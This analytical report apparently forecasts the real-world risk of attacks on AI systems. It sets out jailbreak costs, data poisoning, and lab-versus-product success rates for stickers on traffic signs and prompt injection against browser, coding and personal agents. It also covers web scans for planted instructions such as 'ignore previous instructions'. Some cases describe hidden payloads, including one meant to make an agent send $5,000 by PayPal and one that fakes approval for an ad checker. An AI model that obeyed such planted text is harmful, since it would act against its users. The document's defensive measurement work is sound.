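| Attack | Source | Cost of inventing the technique | Cost of repeating it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers | UK AI Security Institute | Months of research; several weeks for another researcher to reproduce with help | About $330 and 660,000 queries | Accounts exempt from bans |
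| Automated jailbreak of GPT-5's input filter | UK AI Security Institute | Same technique | About $210 and 800,000 queries | Accounts exempt from bans |
| New jailbreak for biological misuse, written by a specialist | UK AI Security Institute | More than 7 hours | Not measured | Skilled specialist |
| Random combinations of known jailbreaks | Timm and colleagues | Software not priced | $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attacker has FAR.AI's software |
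| Buying lapsed web addresses | Carlini and colleagues | Not priced | $60 to taint 0.01% of a dataset | Datasets and prices of 2022 |
| Malicious bug reports | Przymus and colleagues | Not priced | About $0.0003 per report | Copied projects, no maintainers |

For the automated jailbreaks, "repeating" means using a finished program to search for a new jailbreak. Reusing one that someone has already found is even cheaper. If 1,000 people split the $330 cost of finding a jailbreak, each would pay 33 cents and could use it until the developer blocked it.

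Suppose the several weeks of work needed to reproduce the institute's attack are worth $15,000 in wages. An attacker would then pay about $15,330 for the first jailbreak and $330 for the next. If someone leaked the program, the first would also cost $330, about 98% less. The institute withheld its code and some details of the method for this reason. A forecast based on the $330 figure should include the chance that criminals obtain or rebuild the program during the forecast period.

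### Novices, experts and automated attackers

The skill an attack needs may have little to do with machine learning. In a 2021 contest called MLSEC, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The first-place team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on domain expertise, in this case knowledge of phishing. A forecaster who counted only machine-learning specialists as capable attackers would have left these people out.

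The contest also shows why the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. The winning team submitted its solution last, and the third-placed team submitted first. A criminal whose phishing site will be online for only a day might prefer the quicker method, even if it takes nearly twice as many queries.

Expertise made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests. Besides the 1,000 random combinations, Timm and colleagues tested 500 chosen by one experienced specialist. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the specialist's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But the specialist mostly did better in areas where random search had already found weaknesses, so a novice with the right software could make up for a lack of expertise against these two models by paying for more attempts.

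*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) directly compared human attackers with an automated one. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an AI agent to come across during its work, such as a message in a calendar entry, and tried to make the agent do something its user had not asked for. The automated attacker used a language model, which proposed a text, received feedback on the result and tried again, up to 800 times.

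People and the program both attempted 29 of the same scenarios:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The program did better than two of the three people who tried every scenario and came close to the best one. A novice who can run software would therefore have access to considerable skill.

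The 100% figure partly reflects the number of people involved. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. The program had only one run at each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would improve its results. The group's result is more relevant to forecasting an attack that would spread after one person discovered it, while the individual results are more relevant if each criminal has to work out the attack alone.

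Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. An attacker who hides text in a stranger's email usually can't, but one who can buy the same agent can practise on it first and send the victim only text that worked. The contest may therefore be fairly realistic for popular products and much less so for a company's private system.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, and they deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results are strong evidence that these defences can be broken, but weaker evidence about how much an attack would cost a criminal.

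Larger contests show how often ordinary attempts fail. The UK AI Security Institute reports 62,000 vulnerabilities from a test of AI agents with the security company Gray Swan. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues report 1.8 million attempts in the contest. If each vulnerability corresponds to one successful attempt, about one attempt in 29 worked. Success was much rarer on some targets in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, where 0.2% of submissions, or about one in 500, worked against the model GPT-5 Mini with one defence in place. They point out that such averages mix experts with beginners and with people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

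AI models now do much of the labor these attacks require. An open-weight model wrote the malicious bug reports, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the texts in the automated search. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their program's attacks, only variations on ideas already in the literature or on the internet. Recombining known ideas is enough to break many systems, and models more capable than the 2025 one they used may be better at inventing techniques.

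Defenders use the same methods on a much larger scale. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, more than 3,000 times the $330 cost of the institute's automated attack on Anthropic's safeguard. A developer that finds a weakness first can fix it before release. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the developer missed, and may find it on a smaller budget by using a new search technique.

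Automation therefore increases the number of capable attackers more than the price alone would indicate, because hundreds of criminals can run the same program without the long training a specialist needs. Automation also makes measured prices go out of date faster, since both the attacker's program and the developer's safeguards can change within weeks.

### What the prices leave out

Most of these experiments end when the model misbehaves, so they leave out the further costs a criminal would have. This omission can distort every factor in the formula for expected successful attacks.

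**Failed attempts.** The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* broke GPT-5 Mini in 47% of cases when a defence called Spotlighting was in place. The median number of queries was 73.5, but Nasr and colleagues calculated it only from the successful searches. Each failed search used 800 queries. If 73.5 is typical of the successes, the attacker needs

73.5 + (0.53 / 0.47) × 800 ≈ 980 queries per success

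A forecaster who used only the median would expect about 13 times too many successes from a fixed budget. An attacker who gave up after 200 queries would reduce the average from 980 queries per success to about 300, if no successes were lost. The 980 figure already includes failed attempts, so also multiplying by the 47% success rate would count the failures twice.

**Bans.** Suppose an attacker without the institute's exemption needs 660,000 queries, half of them set off the filter, and the company bans an account after 100 such warnings. The attacker then needs 3,300 accounts, which at $5 each cost $16,500, or 50 times the reported $330. These figures are invented. A company might also recognise the pattern and block the whole group of accounts. An estimate that ignores bans therefore overstates the number of attempts per attacker. This error does not arise for open-weight models, because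 an attacker who runs a model on their own computer has no account to lose.

Researchers test their own copies of a system or have the developer's cooperation, so their experiments cannot measure how much the fear of arrest deters attackers. If an attacker sees a one-in-1,000 chance of a punishment they would pay $500,000 to avoid, the risk adds $500 to the cost of the attack, which is more than the automated jailbreaks cost. Estimates that ignore this risk overstate the number of willing attackers, especially among people with respectable jobs and a lot to lose. Legal risk matters less to state employees and to criminals in countries that rarely prosecute such crimes.

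**Finding victims.** In a prompt-injection experiment, the right agent always reads the planted text and has the permissions the attack requires. On a real website, few visitors may meet these conditions. Suppose 1,000 AI agents visit a page, 2% are of the vulnerable type, and 5% of those can send money. Only one visitor is then a suitable victim, so an injection that works 90% of the time in the laboratory would produce 0.9 thefts per 1,000 visits. Applying the laboratory rate to every visit would wrongly predict 900. Most jailbreaks don't need this correction, because the attacker is the model's user and has no victim to find at that stage.

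Making a model misbehave does not necessarily give an attacker anything valuable. An attacker who steals money still has to move it, and one who uses a malicious bug report to get a flaw into software has to exploit that flaw after release. Someone who jailbreaks a model has to turn its answer into a working weapon or cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its measure of jailbreak success does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Forecasters who ignore these later steps may count successful jailbreaks as successful crimes, and will overestimate how many people find an attack worthwhile.

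All five omissions make attacks look more likely than they are, but other features of the experiments make them look less likely. Researchers test only some of the available methods, and an attacker may know a cheaper one. Automated scoring can also miss successes. Timm and colleagues' scoring program missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks when checked against human judgement, so finding a jailbreak may be cheaper than they estimated. Most experiments also assign the full cost to a single attacker, although attackers can share costs.

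Comparing two laboratory prices still leaves out an attacker's other costs. Suppose bans, legal risk and cashing out add $5,000 to the cost of an attack. If the cost of a specialist's time rises from $17 to $700, as in the institute's comparison, the total rises from $5,017 to $5,700. The criminal's costs then rise by only about 14%, despite the 40-fold increase in the laboratory, and this would deter few people who already have the necessary skill. The need for that skill could still prevent most attacks if hardly any criminals can find or hire someone who can invent a new jailbreak.

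## Do laboratory attacks work on deployed systems?

A laboratory attack usually targets a model that researchers can inspect or query freely. A criminal has to attack a product, in which the model is only one part, so the formula for expected attacks should use the success rate against the product. For attacks on image recognition, that rate can be far lower than the published one. For attacks on AI agents, the drop is often smaller, and a product can even be easier to attack than the model inside it.

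### What an attack loses on its way to a product

Suppose a seller wants an online marketplace to accept a photograph of a banned item. In the textbook form of evasion, the seller has a copy of the marketplace's image model. They can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the model's output, and adjust the pixels step by step until the model accepts the photograph.

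A real marketplace keeps its model secret, so the seller can't compute the gradient. They could train a substitute model on similar pictures, make a picture that fools the substitute, and hope it also fools the real model. They could also upload many slightly different pictures and learn from the responses, but the marketplace may limit uploads or close the account.

The seller also learns less from each query than a researcher usually does. If the model returns a score, such as "83% likely to be banned", the seller can see that a change has helped even if the decision stays the same. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show this. Some systems give outsiders no direct answer, and Apruzzese and colleagues call these "invisible". They describe a commercial phishing detector whose verdict an attacker can see only by subscribing to the security company's product, visiting the phishing page and waiting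 for it to appear on a blocklist.

The marketplace may shrink or compress each picture before passing it to the model, which can erase fine changes. It may then check the seller's account and the text of the listing. Staff may review uncertain cases, as analysts do for the phishing detector, so a person may still see a picture that only just fools the model. An attacker who has to print an altered image and put it up in the street must also contend with changes in distance, angle and light, which all affect what a camera records.

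These losses multiply, as some invented rates show:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Share still working |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the seller's substitute model | 90% | 90% |
| Also fools the marketplace's model | 50% | 45% |
| Survives shrinking and compression | 60% | 27% |
| Passes checks on the account and listing | 50% | 13.5% |
| Passes human review | 40% | 5.4% |

If the seller could make 50 independent attempts, each with a 5.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 94%. In practice, whatever stopped the first picture will probably stop similar ones, and the seller may lose an account with each failure.

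Extra components can also give attackers more targets. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack in which a picture turned into a different one when the system shrank it. The attack succeeded even though the model labelled the shrunken picture correctly.

### Facebook's four layers

Research on evading spam detectors often assumes a single classifier that examines a post and visibly blocks or allows it. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include an employee of Facebook's owner Meta, describe a very different system. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get past four layers:

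1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
2. The access layer checks whether the user obtained the account or permission legitimately.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting very fast.
4. The application layer examines the content for things such as nudity or hate speech.

The models that researchers usually attack are used mostly in the fourth layer. A spammer whose image always fools the nudity detector will still fail if Facebook recognises the account as fake. The first layer also stops many attempts to learn how the detector works, because sending the detector thousands of test images requires automation.

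A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they may spend days altering a picture when the problem was the account. The layers share information, so a slightly suspicious account may get a lower posting limit rather than a ban. Facebook may remove a post, ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. The same post can get different responses, which makes trial and error unreliable.

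This defence works partly because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, a single spam post earns very little on average, so a spammer has to post a lot, which makes them conspicuous. Someone who patiently imitated an ordinary user might get past the activity layer, but few people would bother for so little money. Limits on volume are much less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs only one post to get through, such as a false announcement meant to move a share price. The Facebook case is therefore a reason to lower estimates for mass attacks more than for targeted ones.

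### The access that research papers assume

Few researchers test their attacks against systems like Facebook's. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers chosen from 1,549 conference papers, and only 20% of the 88 included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Images were the test data in 63%, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals already have a reason to evade detection. Three papers gave a cost in money, but only for equipment or queries. One used projectors, some of which sold for a few hundred dollars, and the other two needed a few dollars' worth of queries.

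*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems about what outsiders could access. Outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires, in 4.1% of cases. They had access to the inputs, with or without access to the model, in 34.6% of cases, and to the training data in 6.6%.

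They also compared the number of queries each system allowed with the number that published attacks needed:

| Queries | Practitioners' systems allowing this many | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
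| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining practitioners did not answer. The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100. A developer can add a limit in an afternoon, so an attack that depends on unlimited queries may stop working as soon as someone notices it.

Research on model stealing often makes further assumptions. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Many of the attacks used the model's confidence scores, which a product may not show. Only a few of the papers stated their threat model explicitly, and some of those tested a different one.

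Of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Few companies would give an outsider that much control, but an attacker could tamper with public data before a company collects it. Among surveyed practitioners who kept their training data closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and about 17% took more than half. Almost half of all respondents also adapted models that someone else had trained, so poisoning could reach them through the supplier.

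The percentage of training data that is poisoned matters even less for large language models, because Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the dataset. The gap in poisoning budgets is a good reason to doubt that poisoning would work on a bank's private fraud model, but not to doubt that it would work on a model trained on text from the whole web.

The survey is a limited guide to today's risks. The answers date from spring and summer 2023, come mostly from Europe and North America, and cover only the access that practitioners knew about. Each project counts once, so a chatbot with a hundred million users would have the same weight as a factory's internal model. The survey also excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The figures therefore describe conventional machine learning much better than they describe AI agents.

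### Traffic signs and real cars

Repeating published attacks on commercial products is a direct way to measure the gap. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested stickers meant to make a car's camera miss a traffic sign. They rebuilt three attacks from earlier papers and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands, which they borrowed or rented. Manufacturers keep their sign-recognition models secret, so the researchers designed each attack on two substitutes.

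One car could recognise both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and the others recognised one type each. Combining these five pairings of car and sign with the three attacks and two substitutes gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past the sign three times for each combination. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacks had not been designed for.

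The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. An attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed against every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from one car on all three drives. Only two attacks worked, both against that car's recognition of stop signs, and neither hid speed-limit signs from it.

One likely reason for the failures is that many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still registered the sign. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If it works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign at all ten only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Storing signs helps an attacker who wants the car to register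 a fake one, because the car has to detect it only once. A fake sign that is detected 10% of the time at each of ten independent moments would succeed 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory, the reported success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less. This happened even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, so secrecy alone does not explain the gap.

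The 6.67% figure applies to an attacker who puts up one sticker without knowing which cars will pass. An attacker who rents the vulnerable car first can find a sticker that works on it every time. Even then, success in the test meant that the car failed to display the sign, which an attentive driver can still see.

The low test speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the camera had more chances to recognise the sign. The tests took place on sunny afternoons, and rain or poor light could change the result.

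### Prompt injection in working products

Agents that read web pages and messages have done worse in similar tests. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) recorded a 62.2% success rate for indirect prompt injection against Gemini 3 Pro in a research environment for browser tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites attack success rates above 60% on benchmarks and of 50 to 80% in tests of commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. There is therefore little evidence that coding agents show the eightfold drop seen with traffic signs.

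A public contest gave much lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection, because the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But, as in the earlier contests, these rates combine the results of experts and beginners.

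*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested four browser products on a live web page of reviews. The researchers planted text in the page, asked each product's agent for a recommendation, and counted how often it chose the attacker's listing. A plain instruction worked in 20% of trials on Microsoft Edge with Copilot and never on Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's Codex browser. A different text, which exploited the way agents respond to safety warnings, worked in 100% of trials on Edge, 60% on Comet and 20% on Codex. The two texts worked equally often on Brave's assistant. Each attack had only 20 trials, so the 20% for Codex is four successes. Even so, testing only the plain instruction would have made Comet and Codex look safe when both were vulnerable.

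*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, set up with working email, chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Each of five models faced 169 attacks. The overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but success depended heavily on how the attack reached the agent. Planted emails worked in 2 to 20% of cases, depending on the model, while messages in a group chat worked every time on all five.

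The group chat attacks worked because OpenClaw's software passed messages from anyone in the group to the model in the same format as messages from the user, so the model had little basis for treating them differently. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded when the model was Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Without those, the attack success rate would have been 3 out of 154, or about 2%. A forecast based only on how well the model resists malicious emails would have missed group chats, the easiest route of attack.

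Attack success rates for a single model can range from zero to nearly 80%, depending on the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance would have grown to 86% after only ten. The slower rise suggests that the model is easy to attack in some situations and almost impossible to attack in others, so a forecaster can't calculate the risk from repeated attempts using only the single-attempt rate.

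| Attack | Rate in research | Rate on a product | Source of the product rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers that hide traffic signs | 51.6% on average | 6.67% across four car models | Wang and colleagues |
| Text planted for browser agents | 62.2% for Gemini 3 Pro | 0 to 20% for a plain instruction and 20 to 100% for a safety warning, on Edge, Comet and Codex | *Voluntary Servitude* |
| Text planted for coding agents | Above 60% on agent benchmarks | 50 to 80% | *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* |
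| Text planted for a personal agent | 0.5 to 8.5% per contest attempt | 10.7 to 29.6% | Zhao and colleagues |

Only the traffic-sign row compares the same attacks in both settings. The other rows combine different models, goals and counting methods, so their differences do not measure the effect of deployment alone.

Other tests show that an attack is possible but not how often it works. *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (Darinor, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven AI browsers. In four of them, an injection on one website could make the agent expose data from another, which ordinary browsers are built to prevent. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got past the safeguards of browsers including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026)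 reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Researchers have little reason to announce a failed attack, so we can't calculate a success rate from such reports.

Developers have also made progress. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. Improved safeguards made the extension considerably harder to attack than the launch version. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that 1% of attacks still succeeded and calls this a meaningful risk. For the later model Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. However, the browser results come from Anthropic's own tests, and *Voluntary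 Servitude* found that a new kind of text can work where familiar ones fail.

### How far to lower an estimate

The gap between laboratory and deployment conditions justifies a much lower estimate for many published attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many threats to machine learning do not justify the cost and lost accuracy of a hardened model, because other design choices can reduce the risk. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see these models and have no normal way to query them. Changing one feature of the network traffic also often forces a change in others, which makes a gradient-based attack even harder.

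But *A No-Defense Defense* also cites the view that the most practical attacks on these systems are simple changes made blindly, which these barriers do little to stop. The barriers should therefore lower the estimated likelihood of evasion in general much less than that of attacks using the methods in research papers.

Several of the barriers do not apply to attacks on language-model agents. An attacker can buy a copy of the agent to practise on, so they need no substitute model and can watch what the agent does instead of relying on a score. Text also reaches the victim's machine exactly as the attacker wrote it, unaffected by physical conditions such as weather. The attacker needs no account with the victim's company, because the agent is designed to read pages and messages from strangers.

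Filters and human approval help prevent attacks. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for suspicious text and rules that blocked risky actions or sent them to a person for approval. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero, and the defence interrupted only nine of 899 actions during ordinary work. They had written the rules with these attacks in mind, so other attacks could succeed more often. The result still suggests that estimates should depend heavily on whether an agent can send money or files without a person's approval.

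The planted text also has to reach the agent. In a separate experiment in *Voluntary Servitude*, a model answered questions using pages that a search system had found. The attack succeeded in 30 to 57% of cases when the system matched keywords, but in 1 to 31% when it used a more selective method based on meaning.

Once the text reaches many agents, a low success rate gives much less protection than it does for traffic signs. If 100,000 agents read a planted page and 1% of them obey it, the attacker succeeds 1,000 times with one piece of text.

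## Scans, logs and decoys: what is seen on live systems

A malicious page is dangerous only if someone has planted it and agents come across it. Researchers can partly measure how often that happens by reading the logs of security products in use, searching archived copies of the web, or setting up decoys and waiting for attackers.

### A month of phishing-detector logs

Some security companies use image-recognition models to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one large company's detector works. The detector compares each new page with the genuine pages of the brands it tracks. It classifies close imitations as phishing and pages that resemble none of the genuine ones as harmless, and it queues pages in between for human analysts.

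Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data of this kind from a well-known security company. In July 2022 alone, the company's phishing detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. They closely examined a small set of the remaining pages and found tricks that phishers have known for decades, such as blurring or cropping a logo.

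Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had computed gradients, but they qualified this with the legal term "probatio diabolica", which means a proof that nobody can supply. Proving that attackers never compute gradients would require knowing how every evasive page was made, and that usually can't be determined from a finished image. Proving that attackers do compute them is hard for the same reason. The researchers accept that real attackers may already do so, and they call for forensic methods that could determine whether they do.

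Another reason for caution is that analysts see only the near misses. If a phisher optimised a page so well that the model was confident it was harmless, the page would never enter the queue. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that advanced ones are rare. They are weaker still for other kinds of detector, because they contain only phishing pages. Yet *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites the same study as support for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

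A page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive pages from late 2022 to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Most participants easily recognised some pages as fakes, but a few well-made ones deceived most participants, including IT experts. Most of the several hundred pages the company supplied were poorly made, so a count of evasive pages is likely a poor guide to the number of victims.

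### Google's search of the public web

Prompt injection on websites is easier to look for because the attacker has to leave the text where other people's AI agents can read it. Google searched for it in Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month.

A program first picked out pages containing phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of these pages were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote such phrases to explain the attack. Google's Gemini model then classified the purpose of each suspicious passage and checked whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results.

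Besides pranks and self-promotion, Google found site owners who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Others wanted to keep AI systems away, including one who sent them to a page that never finishes loading. One promotional text seemed to come from automated marketing software. Only a few pages contained attempts to steal data, and the example Google published was a site owner's experiment.

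Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that growth continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google gave only the percentage, and whether the rise could be chance depends on the counts. A rise from 2,500 cases to 3,300 would be far too large to be chance, but a rise from 25 to 33 could easily be, because two independent counts of that size typically differ by seven or eight even when nothing has changed.

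### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published the counts that Google left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases, many of them variants of "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and inspecting them by hand, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

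They then added material from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. This brought the total to about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Khodayari and colleagues selected the extra pages because they contained the phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures can show how common injections are. The larger collection is better for showing what people want from them:

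| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

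Some injections have more than one aim. The first row includes 157 that give commands, such as an order to delete a database.

Few of the people who write these texts resemble the attackers in research papers. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written 81% of the injections, and visitors had left only 2%, in places such as comment sections. Many of the writers seem to be site owners who resent AI companies for collecting their content. They also copy one another, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the larger collection. The most common template asks the AI system to return random numbers.

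The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, so page counts can change a lot for trivial reasons. One template, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages of two hosts. If the owner of such a site changed one setting, hundreds of injections could appear or disappear at once. A rise like the one Google reported would be more convincing if the number of separate sites also rose.

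Most of the injections were also old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year before, 66% already contained an injection, as did 93% of those with a copy from three months before. A snapshot therefore mostly shows instructions that have accumulated, and the number added each month is far smaller than the total.

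### Expected hijacks per million page visits

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injections that people have planted. They took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

Small models that received the page as plain text obeyed the injected instruction most often, in 8% of runs. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML, the code behind a page. HTML can reveal that an instruction is invisible to human readers, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, obeyed in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

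These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an agent would obey a planted instruction while browsing:

affected pages = 9,676 / 1.2 billion ≈ 0.8 per 100,000 URLs, or 8 per million

hijacks per million visits = 8 × compliance rate

| Models and page format | Compliance rate | Hijacks per million visits | If the scan missed half the affected pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, plain text | 8% | 0.64 | 1.3 |
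| All 13 models, plain text | 3.9% | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Closed-source models, all formats | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Most of these hijacks would only spoil a summary. In the larger collection, 10 of the 11,722 pages contained instructions meant to steal data. If that share held across the web, and if models followed such instructions as often as requests for random numbers, the middle row would imply one successful instruction to hand over data in about 3.8 billion visits. The true rate could well be lower, because a model that follows a planted instruction when writing a summary may still refuse to send anyone a password.

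The last column assumes that the scan missed half the affected pages. Researchers could estimate that share by having two teams search the same snapshot with different methods. If one team finds 100 affected pages, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, then the first team found half of the second team's pages. It probably found about half of all affected pages too, so the total is around 200. This works only if the methods are truly different. The scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues both began with phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so their lists would overlap heavily and the estimate would leave out attackers who word things differently.

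Doubling the estimate also assumes that the missed injections are no more effective than the ones found. Attackers who avoid the familiar phrases may write more effective text, like the safety warning in *Voluntary Servitude*. If the injections on the eight missed pages per million worked 20% of the time, they would add 1.6 hijacks to the middle row's 0.31, making the total about six times the original estimate.

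Agents don't visit pages at random either. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular sites, and a concentration on sites ranked between 100,000th and millionth. An agent that mostly reads popular sites would therefore meet fewer injections than one would expect from the table, while an agent that follows search results to obscure sites could meet more, particularly if attackers have tampered with the results.

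### Cases published by security companies

Companies that sell security products have published individual cases, some more alarming than anything in the academic data. These companies have a commercial reason to emphasise danger. A list of cases can show that a kind of attack exists, but it can't give a rate without the number of pages searched.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already checked it, and repeated the word "APPROVED". Unit 42 believes this is the first reported real case of an injection meant to get past an AI advertisement checker. Unit 42 also identified 22 techniques that attackers used to build or hide their instructions.

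Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively using prompt injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working advertisement checker. It rates severity from low to critical by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which instructions succeed. A hidden command to wipe a server can therefore rank as critical even if no agent has obeyed it.

Forcepoint's list has the same problem. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a hidden comment that gives an AI agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 by PayPal, and page metadata that steers agents towards a donation link on the payment service Stripe. Both are plainly attempts to get money. Others are harder to take seriously. Sewani classes one as denial of service, but it contains a claim of copyright protection followed by a request for a poem about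 corn. Another contains a request for an API key, a code that gives access to a paid service, but also an instruction to the AI system not to reveal "the flag", which is what players hunt for in hacking games.

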